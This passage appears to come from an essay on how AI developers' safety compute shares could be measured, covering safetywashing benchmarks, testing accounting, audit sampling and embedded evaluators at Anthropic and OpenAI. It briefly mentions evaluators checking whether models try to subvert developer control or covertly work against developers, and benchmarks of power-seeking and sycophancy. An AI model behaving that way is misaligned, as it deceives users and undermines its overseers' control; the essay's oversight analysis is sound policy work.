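Counting all testing as safety spending would be less of a problem if all the tests measured safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety benchmarks do. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They then gave each model a single ability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of scores on which the models differ most. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' scores on those benchmarks. Finally, they compared the models' rankings on ability with their rankings on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

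A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the two rankings were identical. Ren and colleagues treat anything under 40 percent as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
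| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking in text games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's views back | −66.8% |

So a developer could expect a more able model to score better on TruthfulQA even if the developer had done no safety work. TruthfulQA scores also had an 83 percent correlation with training compute. In the extreme case, a developer could call its main training run a safety investment because the run raised a "safety" score. Ren and colleagues call such claims safetywashing. They fault Google DeepMind for using part of a bias benchmark as a safety metric, even though that part had a 77 percent correlation with ability and the benchmark's creators included it as an ordinary question-answering comparison.

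This finding is good evidence against trusting a benchmark's name, but running these tests could still be safety work. A virology test is supposed to track ability, because the ability is the danger. If it were scored so that higher meant safer, its correlation with general ability would presumably be strongly negative, and the test would still be worth running. The finding is most useful for benchmarks that developers call safety tests because a high score sounds reassuring. If such a benchmark ranks models in nearly the same order as a general exam, its compute should count as quality testing. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with ability, which would make this fairly easy to check.

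The models in the study are old, with Llama-3 70B among the strongest, and nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on current ones. Some of the correlations could well have changed. For example, if developers have since trained their models against flattery, more capable models might no longer be more sycophantic.

### What a narrow definition misses

Excluding all testing from the safety share, as a sceptic might propose, would be unfair to careful developers. Suppose a rival of the invented developer also puts 2 million chip-hours into safety research but uses only 50,000 a year for hazard testing, compared with the invented developer's 1 million. If testing did not count, both would report a safety share of 2 percent.

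The careful developer can even look worse. If it buys enough extra chips for another 10 million chip-hours of hazard testing, *C* rises to 110 million while *R* stays the same, so its share falls to 1.8 percent. A regulator that set a minimum share on this basis would discourage the tests it presumably wants. Excluding hazard testing from *C* as well as *R* would remove the penalty, but the developer would still get no credit for the tests.

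Counting only compute also leaves out work done by people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of R&D spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than to people. The proposal is meant to measure how far AI is taking over AI research, but the same records would help measure safety spending. If six testers worked for four months at an invented cost of $300,000 a year each and used $20,000 of compute, the exercise would cost $620,000, and compute would be about 3 percent of that.

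Replacing people with compute can also make the work worse. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. If safety work were measured by its share of compute, the agents' reading would count for more than the researchers' own.

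### Separate lines and a published rule

The simplest remedy is to publish the share with and without testing. The hypothetical developer would report 2 percent for safety research alone, 3 percent with hazard testing added and 6 percent with all testing included, along with the number of models it released. This works even if people disagree about what counts as safety. The developer would have to log safety research, hazard testing and quality testing separately, and it could list staff time for each to show work that uses little computing power.

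Anthropic's July figure of 6 percent shows why the separate lines matter. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists evaluation, alignment and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) among the safety uses of compute that Anthropic wants to measure. This suggests that the 6 percent includes at least some testing, but it doesn't show how much or which kind.

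Companies also need a rule for dual-purpose runs. Anthropic already counts ties as capability work. Dean and Larsen would go further and count anything that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather wrongly count some harmless work as capabilities than miss capability work. Under either proposal, the machine-learning competitions would probably count as capability work, even when a developer runs them to look for danger. That undercounts safety a little, but it leaves much less room to inflate the safety share.

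Both proposals are meant to slow AI progress, though, and they would need changes before anyone used them to report a safety share. Westover and Sheffield's non-capabilities category can include narrow product development as well as narrow safety work, so calling the whole category safety would again count product work as safety. They also consider it unimportant how a company classifies work that uses very little compute, as most hazard tests do. Dean and Larsen group evaluations with coding agents and practice attempts in reinforcement learning under internal inference, meaning the company's own use of its models. They divide internal inference into capabilities and safety but don't list testing separately.

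Their ideas about auditing carry over better. A company would publish its figures every two weeks, say, and a third party would verify them. The report would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they use. If an attacker-training run used a fifth of that compute, the chance of missing it would be 0.8<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.1 percent. A virology test that used a thousandth of the compute would appear only about 3 percent of the time. This is about right for catching inflation, since large runs change the share most.

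Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish the figures where false reporting is penalized, starting with the safety frameworks they file under California's SB 53 and moving later to financial disclosures. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error could be larger than the 4 percent for non-capabilities R&D in their sample.

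### Evaluators inside the companies

Computer logs don't show why a developer ordered a run, but embedded evaluators could ask. These are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to bring some in when Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By late November, Anthropic had come much closer than OpenAI to keeping its promise.

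Anthropic made a questionable choice in naming Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and Tom's Guide points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer they assess.

METR is a stronger check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the terms. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools like those of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto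 what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

It's less clear whether any of this will produce a verified safety share. Anthropic said in September that its evaluators would monitor how it allocates compute, but its October update gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. Both statements can hold if METR sees the records and publishes only its conclusion, for instance that Anthropic calculated its share by the rule it announced. No evaluator appears to have published such a check yet.

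METR also had inside access to Anthropic in a separate project that began before the embedded programme. In November, METR concluded from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. A report on a safety share might need fewer redactions, because METR could confirm how Anthropic classified its runs without revealing what made its research faster.

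OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a fairly narrow assignment:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developer's control.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
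- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the insides of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that the programme exists but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

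These limits would make a safety share harder to check. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If the engineer who ordered a run says it was really for the product, OpenAI could decline to confirm that. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined, which would be of some use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

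None of the four assignments covers how OpenAI counts its compute. Transluce's comes closest to being useful here, because *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises a review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests, which chip-hours don't measure.

Adding compute to such an assignment wouldn't require a new kind of institution. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators publicly verify or falsify them. The proposal concerns models that covertly work against their developers, but the same method would suit a safety share. A developer could claim that 3 percent of its R&D compute went to safety research and hazard testing under a published rule, and an evaluator could check the largest runs and report whether they fit the claim. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge would be an obvious first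 claim to check, once the company has said what counts toward it.
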